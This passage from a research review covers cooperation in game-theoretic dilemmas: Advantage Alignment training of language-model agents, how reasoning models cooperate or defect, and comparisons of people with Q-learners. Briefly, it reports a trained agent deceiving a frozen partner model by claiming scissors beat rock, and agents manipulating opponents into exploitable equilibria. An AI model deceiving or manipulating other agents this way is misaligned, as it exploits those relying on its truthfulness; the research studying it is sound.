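LOLA is impractical for language models because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, measures how much better the results were than the average for comparable games. GRPO reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces that with

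A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, and an agent cooperates in the second round at an advantage of −1 to itself and +3 to its partner. If its own advantage in the first round was +2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43. The total is 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the first round's advantage was −2, the total is −3.43, and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help a partner after things have gone well for it and to stop helping after they have gone badly.

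Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained in this way averaged 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents that always cooperate with each other earn 3. With β set to 0 and the rest of the training unchanged, they averaged 1.0. Each figure comes from three training runs. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games, from eight runs.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
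| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperative | 134 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |
| Cooperative against greedy | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners, while the cooperative agents lost a lot. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited partners that cooperated no matter what the other players did, as selfish players should.

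The averages include some failures, since two of the eight runs in each of these two games ended in greedy play. If those runs earned exactly the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm, out of a possible 128 or so. The method has also worked only with Qwen-2.5 so far. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, another open model, broke down and produced malformed text.

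Another experiment supports the explanation of why naive learners defect. Piche and colleagues froze a trained Advantage Alignment agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent against it in Trust-and-Split. The new agent learned to cooperate because its partner already rewarded cooperation. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, a new agent trained the same way learned to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore adapts an agent to its partner, and the agent learns to play greedily when that partner is another naive learner or is too trusting.

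If both players know the game lasts ten rounds, theory predicts that they will defect in every round. A selfish agent that counted the rounds could profit by defecting in the tenth, but an average of 2.96 allows very little defection. Piche and colleagues report that training with a random number of rounds made no difference, so the agents had probably not learned to exploit the ending.

Opponent shaping does not necessarily favor cooperation. Piche and colleagues cite work by Segura and others (2025) in which language-model agents steered their opponents into equilibria that let the agents exploit them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) and *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) continue research on these methods.

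### Models that bring their habits to the game

In most studies of language models in social dilemmas, researchers describe the rules in a prompt and record what the model chooses, without training it on the game. Any cooperation or defection comes from the model's earlier training, the wording of the prompt and whatever reasoning the model does before it answers.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single round of a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2. Each unit contributed returns only 0.5 to its contributor, so free-riding is the dominant strategy. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of this drop. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer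 reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

The steps may have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning. GPT-4o generated them itself from the original prompt, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials of a single-round game.

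| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, but reasoning was neither necessary nor sufficient for defection. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated even when it used reasoning.

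In groups of four that played ten rounds, o1 also affected the other models. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on and o1 cooperated more. The cooperation rate in these groups ended below 50 per cent. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

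Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a longer game with seven copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, an agent joined one of two institutions, only one of which let members reward or punish each other. It then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In an institution with m members, each token returns 1.6/m to its contributor, so without sanctions free-riding is dominant whenever there are at least two members. An agent alone in an institution should contribute everything.

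| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning settings at the bottom all contributed less on average than the four ordinary models. But among the o3-mini settings, contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The evidence is thin, because o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview had only one run each.

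The prompt gave these models the rules but no goal, so the prediction for selfish players does not strictly apply to them. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by telling each model to maximize its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, running Gemini both with and without reasoning.

In single-play dilemmas, the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they were reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated in about half of its choices and free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Li and Shirado had found that GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials in a similar game. The two studies differ in several ways, including the instruction to maximize points and the request to reason first, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

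When Tewolde and colleagues repeated the games with a continuation probability of 0.8, the same models' average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation. The models usually justified their choices by their own interest, so they were not defecting regardless of the situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 had little effect. This is consistent with theory, because with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs a continuation probability of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation. A value below 0.5 would have been a harder test.

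### Calculation, recognition or training?

A reasoning model may defect because it compared the payoffs and found that defection was the dominant action, because it recognized a famous game and repeated the textbook answer, or because its training taught it to put its own payoff first. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. Models whose cooperation declined cited Nash equilibrium more often than models whose cooperation increased, by 32 percentage points. But these reasons do little to show whether a model worked out the equilibrium or remembered it.

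Unfamiliar games provide better evidence. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on randomly generated payoff tables without names or stories. The model did well on familiar games, but it came close to an equilibrium in only 34 per cent of tables with two actions per player and 2 per cent of those with five. On the smallest tables, a simple rule that picks the action with the best worst case scored 72 per cent.

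This shows that a correct answer in a famous game can come from recall, but not that the model would miss a dominant action. Nie and colleagues used zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and an equilibrium often requires mixing actions in exact proportions, whereas finding the dominant action in a prisoner's dilemma takes only two comparisons. After training on small games, their models also succeeded on larger games when the extra actions could be eliminated as dominated, but mostly failed when all the actions mattered.

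*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models reason in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than relying on recall. Its evidence is that matches between language models are novel, different models have distinct playing styles, and the models' written explanations track an opponent's behavior. The distinct styles are weak evidence, because differences in training could produce them without any reasoning. The explanations are more persuasive when a model's actions change along with its assessment of the opponent.

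A researcher could also keep the story and change the payoffs. With four players and a multiplier of 5, for example, a selfish model would contribute to a public good if it calculated its payoffs, but free-ride if it only recognized the game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) instead measures a model's probability of defecting after each sentence of its reasoning. If that probability were high before the model had compared any payoffs, calculation probably wouldn't be the cause.

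The clearest evidence of calculation comes from Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, who tested fourteen open-weight and four frontier models in a game of his own design. An agent can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35, or pay a cost k to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. In one experiment, five of the models faced scripted partners, so that paying always made the team succeed. The agent then received a share α of a team reward worth 1. Helping is therefore better for the agent only if

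α > 0.35 + k.

Below that boundary, helping is a dominated strategy for a selfish agent, although it would still benefit the team. Malenfant varied α and k over 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often three models helped near the boundary.

| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
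| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

A model could not have learned this boundary from a textbook, because the game is new and the boundary changes with the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra must have compared the payoffs in some form.

Models did not always choose the dominant action, even when they could identify it. When Malenfant tested whether the models knew which action gave them the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were right every time. Yet Opus helped in 46.3 per cent of all decisions where helping was dominated, and Fable 5 in 97.9 per cent. In some of their written reasons, they acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Misunderstanding the payoffs therefore does not explain their cooperation, which suggests that training had given them aims beyond the assigned payoff.

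Training may also explain defection. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that recent models without a reasoning mode defect because developers now train nearly all models on written reasoning from earlier ones. Nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without such material. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) shows, in a different kind of game, that agents learned to sway other players' decisions when the reward explicitly measured that effect.

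These tendencies also do not carry over reliably from one version of a game to another. In the full version of Malenfant's game, both agents make real choices, and each needs the other's warning to avoid a hazard. Fable 5 searched for the other agent's hazard in 56 per cent of cases when searching was free, but in only 6 per cent when it cost 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed its private interest closely with scripted partners, but here it searched in 70 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.30. At that cost, an agent whose partner searches earns 0.35 by searching too and 0.50 by answering its own question instead, so a selfish agent would not search. An agent trying to maximise the pair's average score would search if it expected its partner to do the same. We cannot tell from the 70 per cent rate whether Sol misjudged its own interest or was pursuing the pair's.

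## How do learned cooperation rates compare with those of people?

People also cooperate in games where theory predicts that selfish players would defect, so their behavior gives researchers a second yardstick. A learner that cooperates in 30 per cent of rounds cooperates more than the one-shot prediction of zero, but may still cooperate much less than students do in the same game.

In the most direct comparison so far, people cooperated more than standard Q-learners in all twelve versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Q-learners set to explore far more than the standard ones cooperated more than people in the versions most favorable to cooperation.

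### What people contribute to a public good

John Ledyard reviewed the early laboratory evidence in *Public Goods* (1995). People who play a linear public goods game once, or for the first time, typically contribute about half of what they have. Contributions then fall as the game is repeated. People also contribute more when the marginal per-capita return is higher, although free-riding is the dominant strategy at any return below 1.

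The decline could come from people slowly learning the dominant action, but it could also happen without anyone learning about the payoffs. Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter argued in 2010 that many people are imperfect conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do but give somewhat less. If everyone gave 90 per cent of the previous round's average, contributions that started at 50 per cent of the endowment would fall to 19 per cent by the tenth round.

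James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion as reasons for cooperating in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995). He paid some participants by how their earnings ranked against other people's. A group cannot raise everyone's rank, so cooperation had no joint benefit, and he attributed any contributions to confusion. Other participants saw their rank but received normal pay. From the comparison, he concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood free-riding and chose to cooperate anyway.

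Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013) argued that kindness explains less of people's cooperation in public-goods games than it seems to. Some of their participants put money into a "black box" and received a payoff, without knowing that their choices affected anyone else. They contributed about as much as people who knew they were in a group. When the researchers made the benefit to others more visible, contributions fell. In a 2016 study with Claire El Mouden, they found that people who matched the contributions of others also matched those of computers, which cannot benefit from kindness.

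Defenders of the kindness explanation can reply that people may treat a computer like a person out of habit, even if they understand the payoffs. They can also cite the restart effect, which Andreoni reported in 1988. Contributions rise again when the experimenter unexpectedly restarts the game, although people who had simply learned that free-riding earns more would have no reason to start contributing again. Burton-Chellew answered in 2022 that the effect also occurs with computer partners and disappears when group members cannot see one another's contributions, which suggests confusion and strategy rather than altruism.

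Much like an independent Q-learner, the black-box participants chose an action, saw a payoff and adjusted. If Burton-Chellew and his co-authors are right, a high human contribution rate in the early rounds partly reflects incomplete learning, and an agent that contributes less may only have learned faster.

### How experience changes cooperation in repeated games

Experience can raise or lower cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. Participants played a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner for each one.

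They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5.

| Repeated game | Continuation probability 0.105 | Continuation probability 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

People hardly respond to the chance of meeting again at first, but they respond strongly once they have experience. This explains why experiments from 1978 and 1983, in which people played only one repeated game per treatment, found a weak effect.

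Across the pooled experiments, people cooperated in the first round of their fifteenth game 17 per cent of the time where mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 53 per cent where it could. Where cooperation was also risk-dominant, the figure was 63 per cent. But rates varied widely around these averages. In one game where cooperation was risk-dominant, only about a third of people cooperated in the first round the seventh time they played.

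The evidence is mixed on whether people cooperate less when they know which round will be the last. Dal Bó (2005) found that people cooperated more in prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending than in games of the same expected length with a known ending. Lugovskyy and colleagues (2015) found no such difference in average contributions to a public good, although contributions fell more sharply by the last round when people knew it was coming.

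### People and Q-learners in twelve games

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared people with Q-learners in the game from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, where T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. They combined three values of R with four discount factors. For people, the discount factor was the probability that the game would continue after each round.

Earlier experiments provided the human data for eight of the twelve games. For the other four, the data came from 240 people recruited in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each person played up to 15 repeated games and switched partners within a group of ten after each one.

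The Q-learners had a memory of one round and a learning rate of 0.15. Their exploration rate started at 1 and declined steadily, falling below 1 per cent after about 9,000 rounds. Training stopped once neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. The researchers then switched off learning and exploration and measured cooperation over 1,000 rounds for each of 1,000 pairs per game.

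The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, with people first and Q-learners second.

| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.35 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learning pairs in every game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. It was not significant in the other four, including the game with R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.90, where the gap was 41 percentage points. The human data for that game came from only six groups, and the Q-learning pairs varied widely, with many close to full cooperation or none. The test compares ranks rather than averages, so a pair that always cooperates ranks above a human group that cooperates 80 per cent of the time.

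The gap between people and Q-learners was largest at R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where mutual cooperation is a risk-dominant equilibrium. People cooperated about 60 per cent of the time, while the Q-learners almost never did.

Kasberger and colleagues tried 75 combinations of memory, learning rate and exploration. For every combination, people cooperated more than the learners, by an average of between 20 and 50 percentage points across the twelve games. Starting the learners with optimistic estimates raised their cooperation from 55 to 71 per cent at R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, but left it at 0.35 per cent when the discount factor was 0.75.

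### What more exploration changes

In the baseline, the learners would try each action in each state about 20 times on average through exploration alone. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this number to 1,000, cooperation at a discount factor of 0.95 rose to 85 per cent with R = 40 and 91 per cent with R = 48, slightly above the human rates of 83 and 88 per cent.

In less favorable games, more exploration reduced cooperation. With R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.95, cooperation fell from 38 to 8 per cent. With R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.90, it fell from 39 to 20 per cent, whereas people in the same game cooperated 80 per cent of the time. More exploration therefore made the learners respond more sharply to the payoffs but did not make them more cooperative in general.

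In another test, the learners explored at least 5 per cent of the time throughout training. With R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.95, they still cooperated in 74 per cent of rounds when the researchers measured them. This result is hard to reconcile with Meylahn and Schäfer's stability measure, under which always defect is more stable than win-stay lose-shift in that game at any discount factor.

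### The strategies behind the rates

Similar cooperation rates can come from different strategies, so Kasberger and colleagues also compared how people and Q-learners played. They read each Q-learner's strategy directly from its table of estimates. For people, they estimated statistically which mixture of known strategies, with occasional mistakes, best explains the observed choices. The table shows the results for R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95.

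| Strategy | People | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger and more lenient versions | 49% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat and its variants | 44% | 6% |
| Win-shift lose-shift | 0% | 64% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 10% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 7% |
| Always defect | 3% | 3% |

Players using win-shift lose-shift, which Bertrand and colleagues called lose-shift, cooperate only after mutual defection. Two players who use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half of all rounds. Kasberger and colleagues introduce the strategy as previously undocumented, but later in the paper they acknowledge that it is the same as lose-shift.

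Q-learners with R = 48 surprisingly cooperated less at a discount factor of 0.95 than at 0.90, because the share using win-shift lose-shift rose from 56 to 64 per cent.

Two players using this strategy are not in equilibrium at any discount factor. After mutual defection, a player who follows it earns 48 by cooperating, while one who deviates earns 50 by defecting on a cooperator. In both cases, the two players defect in the next round and then return to the same point in the cycle. The deviation therefore earns 2 extra points without lowering later payoffs.

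The Q-learners miss this gain because their estimates are slightly wrong. A learner keeps cooperating if it values its position after exploiting a partner too low, relative to its position after mutual cooperation, by more than 2/0.95, or about 2.1 points. The true value of both positions is about 724, so an error of 0.3 per cent is enough. A learner seldom exploits its partner once the cycle has begun, so its estimate for the position after exploitation can remain out of date, as estimates do for memoryless learners. With more exploration, the strategy became less common and win-stay lose-shift took its place.

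By the standard threshold, win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium at R = 32, although Kasberger and colleagues also describe it as one at a discount factor of 0.95. The strategy punishes a defection for only one round, and at R = 32 a defector loses less from that punishment than it gains by defecting, however patient the players are. The 92 per cent of heavily exploring learners that always defected in this game therefore did not overlook a cooperative equilibrium in win-stay lose-shift. Grim trigger is an equilibrium there, but Q-learners hardly ever learned it while they kept the same partner.

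### What makes the comparison unequal

In the main comparison, each Q-learner trained with one partner, while people changed partners after every repeated game. Kasberger and colleagues therefore tested two other arrangements. When the same two learners played many separate games of random length, the results were similar to those in the main comparison. When groups of ten learners changed partners after each game, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless the discount factor was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

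When learners changed partners, win-shift lose-shift also disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Matching the human procedure more closely brought the learners closer to one common human strategy but further from human cooperation rates. The cause is uncertain because groups of ten also trained for longer, and all ten learners had to settle before training ended.

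The difference in training length is even larger. Participants in the four new games made an average of 183 choices each, while the Q-learners needed at least 100 million rounds to meet the stopping rule. The human rates also include the rounds in which people were still learning, whereas the Q-learners' rates cover only play after training.

In the four new games, people cooperated in 68 to 73 per cent of choices in their first repeated game and 86 to 99 per cent in their last. At a discount factor of 0.95, the rate in the last game was 93 per cent with both R = 40 and R = 48. The heavily exploring Q-learners reached 85 and 91 per cent, so their lead over people disappears if the comparison uses experienced people. Learners that remembered two rounds cooperated more than experienced people, reaching 97 and 100 per cent.

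People also start with advantages that a count of training rounds leaves out. The participants had read the payoff table and answered questions about it before playing, and they had a lifetime's experience of dealing with others. They may also have cared about their partner's earnings. A Q-learner has to discover the payoffs and learn reciprocity from scratch, and its reward includes only its own payoff. The comparison therefore shows how people and Q-learners behave under their usual experimental conditions, but it cannot isolate the effect of the learning method.

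### Predicting cooperation from the payoffs

Researchers have long tried to predict human cooperation with an index, a formula that combines the payoffs into one number. Fatima and colleagues list more than a dozen. One of the oldest, which Anatol Rapoport and colleagues proposed in 1965, is

(R − P)/(T − S).

One index of cooperation divides the gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A higher value should mean more cooperation. In Kasberger and colleagues' games, the index is 0.18, 0.39 and 0.61 when the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, is 32, 40 and 48, and people cooperated more as R rose at every discount factor. But the index ignores the discount factor itself, so it is 0.39 for all four games with R = 40, although human cooperation in them ranged from 21 to 83 per cent.

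Other indices measure the loss from cooperating with a defector and the gain from defecting against a cooperator separately. According to Fatima and colleagues, Friederike Mengel found in 2018 that the loss better explained cooperation in games played once, while the gain better explained it in games with a fixed number of rounds.

The basin of attraction of always defect combines the payoffs with the discount factor. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate less as the basin grows, especially when cooperation is risk-dominant, and Kasberger and colleagues found that Q-learners also cooperate less when it is larger. But the basin's size predicts the level of cooperation only imperfectly. It is 0.22 when R = 32 and the discount factor is 0.90, and 0.27 when R = 40 and the discount factor is 0.75. People cooperated more in the second game (60 per cent, against 36 per cent in the first),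 while Q-learners cooperated more in the first (9 per cent, against 0.35 per cent in the second).

A correlation with an index is also weak evidence of why players cooperate. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, Rapoport's index equals g − 1, so it rises with the growth factor g. Their memoryless learners cooperated more at higher g, although they could neither reciprocate nor care about their partners. People and learners can therefore both cooperate more as the index rises, but for different reasons.

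### Learning models fitted to people

A learning model can explain how cooperation changes with experience, which an index alone cannot do. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, fitted one to 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants. In their model, a person learns only whether to cooperate in the first round of each repeated game. The probability of doing so is

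1 / (1 + e^−(a + bΔ + x)).

Here Δ is the discount factor minus the value at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant, a and b are constants fitted to the data, and x represents the person's experience, which starts at zero. After each game, x rises in proportion to the total payoff if the person began by cooperating, and falls in proportion to it if they began by defecting. Payoffs are scaled so that P is 0 and R is 1.

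For example, a person who defects against a cooperator in the first round earns 3.57 on this scale when R = 32, but 1.09 when R = 48. Exploiting a partner therefore reinforces defection more than three times as strongly when R = 32. Four rounds of mutual cooperation earn 4 in either game, so longer games give cooperation more reinforcement.

After the first round, everyone in the model follows the same rule. They keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, keep defecting after mutual defection, and cooperate about a third of the time if only one of the two players cooperated. The model has six parameters, and it predicted average cooperation in sessions it hadn't been fitted to at least as well as more complicated machine-learning methods did.

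The simulated people in this model already respond to their partner's behavior when they arrive, so they only have to learn whether starting with cooperation raises their payoff. A Q-learner has to learn how to respond, and its partner may not yet respond to anything.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also used the model to simulate sessions far longer than a laboratory could run. Cooperation became low when Δ was negative and high when Δ was large. At intermediate values, 90 per cent of the simulated sessions had cooperation rates between 0 and 79 per cent even after 10,000 repeated games. More training might therefore not bring human groups to a single rate that could serve as a benchmark.

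They advise caution about experiments with few sessions in this intermediate range. The largest gap between people and Q-learners, 59 percentage points, occurs in the game with R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.75. That game has a Δ of about 0.14, and human cooperation usually rises with experience when Δ is above 0.15. The human rate of 60 per cent comes from six groups, and another six might give a noticeably different figure. But chance variation is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because the standard deviation across the groups was only 16 percentage points.

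Researchers have used the Bush–Mosteller model, in which players compare their payoffs with an aspiration level, for public goods games. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* applies it to the simulated people in its four-player game with r = 1.6, giving each player one token per round and an aspiration level of 1. If a player contributes a and the other three contribute an average of m, the player earns 1 − 0.6a + 1.2m. This payoff reaches the aspiration level when m is at least half of a. A player who contributes a lot is satisfied, and keeps doing so, only in that case.

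The simulated players contributed more after rounds in which others had contributed more, especially if their own last contribution had been high. This pattern matched earlier findings about people. Fatima and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2010 experiment by Grujić and colleagues, in which many people playing a prisoner's dilemma on a grid chose their actions according to both their neighbors' cooperation and their own last action. The simulated players behaved this way without any concern for others, because each compared only its own payoff with a fixed target. Conditional cooperation in a laboratory therefore doesn't prove that people care about others, though it is compatible with their doing so.

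## What can a cooperation rate of 50 per cent mean?

Two Q-learners that use win-shift lose-shift cooperate in half of all rounds, and so do two agents that choose at random. A cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative, so it doesn't show who cooperated, in which round or in which run.

### Five processes with the same rate

Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, played by many pairs of agents. Each of the following processes gives an overall cooperation rate of 50 per cent:

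- Coin flips: both players choose at random in every round.
- Split runs: half the pairs always cooperate, and the other half always defect.
- Cycling: every pair switches back and forth between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
- Turn-taking: one player defects on the other, and they swap roles after every round.
- Exploitation: player A always cooperates, and player B always defects.

| Process | Both cooperate | Only A cooperates | Only B cooperates | Both defect | Average payoffs of A and B |
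|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.25 and 2.25 |
| Split runs | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2 and 2 |
| Cycling | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2 and 2 |
| Turn-taking | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Exploitation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 and 5 |

The cooperation rate equals the share of rounds with mutual cooperation plus half the share in which only one player cooperates. At a rate of 50 per cent, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation can be anywhere from zero to half. The range is narrower for rates near the extremes. At 95 per cent, both players must cooperate in at least 90 per cent of rounds.

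The average payoff narrows the possibilities. If both players cooperate in a share x of rounds and the overall cooperation rate is 50 per cent, the average payoff per player in this game is 2.5 − x. Pairs therefore earn more when they cooperate simultaneously less often, because a one-sided defection brings them 5 points in total, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection bring an average of 4. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, all five processes would give an average of 2.5, so it would not distinguish them.

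Split runs and cycling have identical rows in the table. They differ only within runs, where each split pair has a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent and every cycling pair has a rate of 50 per cent. A short measurement can hide even this difference. If each phase of a cycle lasts 5,000 rounds and a researcher records only the last 1,000, about 80 per cent of the cycling pairs will stay in one phase throughout the recording and look like split runs. Meylahn and Schäfer avoided this problem by measuring occupation times over very long runs.

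A yes-or-no criterion can also hide cycling. Banchio and Mantegazza ran 1,000 simulations for each growth factor and counted a pair as having learned the Nash equilibrium if both agents defected in more than half of all rounds. Two cycling pairs that behave almost identically, one with 51 per cent mutual defection and the other with 49 per cent, would therefore be classified differently. The paper's plots of individual runs do show the cycles.

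Different processes can also produce the same frequencies of joint outcomes. Suppose that two agents play tit-for-tat and that exploration reverses 5 per cent of their choices. In the long run, each of the four joint outcomes occurs in 25 per cent of rounds, as it would if both agents flipped coins. But a tit-for-tat agent cooperates 95 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 5 per cent of the time after its partner defects, while a coin-flipping agent cooperates half the time whatever its partner did. To detect this difference, a researcher needs to record which joint outcomes follow which, and how often.

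### Telling turn-taking from exploitation

Researchers can tell turn-taking from exploitation by each player's payoff, but only if they calculate it separately for each run. If A is exploited in half of the runs and B in the other half, both players average 2.5 across all runs, just as they do when they take turns.

Equal payoffs within a run are not proof of turn-taking. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, studied a game in which several agents compete for a prize that pays in full only if one agent reaches it alone. They look at every sequence of n consecutive episodes, where n is the number of agents. One of their scores is

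(episodes with a single winner × number of different agents that reached the prize) / n²,

averaged over all such sequences. Perfect turn-taking scores 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lone defector can stand in for the winner. Constant exploitation then scores 0.5. Two players who swap roles only once, halfway through 1,000 rounds, each earn an average of 2.5, but their score is also only just above 0.5.

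Papadopoulos and colleagues' Q-learners often scored above 0.9 on a common measure of fairness, the lowest total payoff divided by the highest. Yet they took turns less well than agents that acted at random. With three agents that could see only one another's current positions, the turn-taking score above was 0.20 for Q-learners and 0.545 for random agents. The payoff ratio also leaves out any agent that earned nothing. If one agent exploited another and they earned 5 and 0, the ratio would therefore be 1, the value for perfect fairness.

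### Groups and the division of labor

In a public goods game, a contribution rate of 50 per cent can mean that every player gives half their tokens or that half the players give all of theirs. The table uses the game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6.

| Pattern | Earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives 10 tokens | 26 each |
| The same two players always give 20 | 16 for each contributor, 36 for each free-rider |
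| Two players give 20, and the roles rotate evenly | 26 each, on average over time |
| Half the groups give everything, half give nothing | 32 each in the first kind of group, 20 each in the second |

The average is 26 in every case, because total earnings in a linear game depend only on the total contribution.

Agents with the same learning rule can end up in different roles. In its mathematical analysis, *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* treats agents with the same exploration temperature as learning identically, but it notes that their first actions can easily make them diverge in simulations. In *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), agents with the same learning method split into cooperators and defectors, and random exploration made the cooperators' value estimates develop very differently from one another.

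In games such as Cleanup, a few agents can maintain a resource for everyone. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that most pairs of independent learners divided the work, with one agent cleaning and the other eating almost all the apples. If cleaning counts as cooperating, these pairs had a cooperation rate of 50 per cent. Yet their score on the study's measure of mutual contribution was 0.0, compared with 0.74 for agents trained to value altruism and fairness. The agents that cleaned may still have been acting selfishly, because cleaning can be a selfish agent's best reply when nobody else cleans.

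Fixed roles can serve the group well and still leave some members badly off. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program for agents in Cleanup to maximize the group's total reward. When waste fills between 15 and 25 per cent of the river, the program sends half the agents to clean, always the same ones. The group did very well, but the worst-off agent's total reward was −182. Rotating the cleaners would spread the work more evenly without changing the cooperation rate. High total rewards do not require such inequality. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the Claude Opus 5.5 team had the highest average return and one of the most equal distributions.

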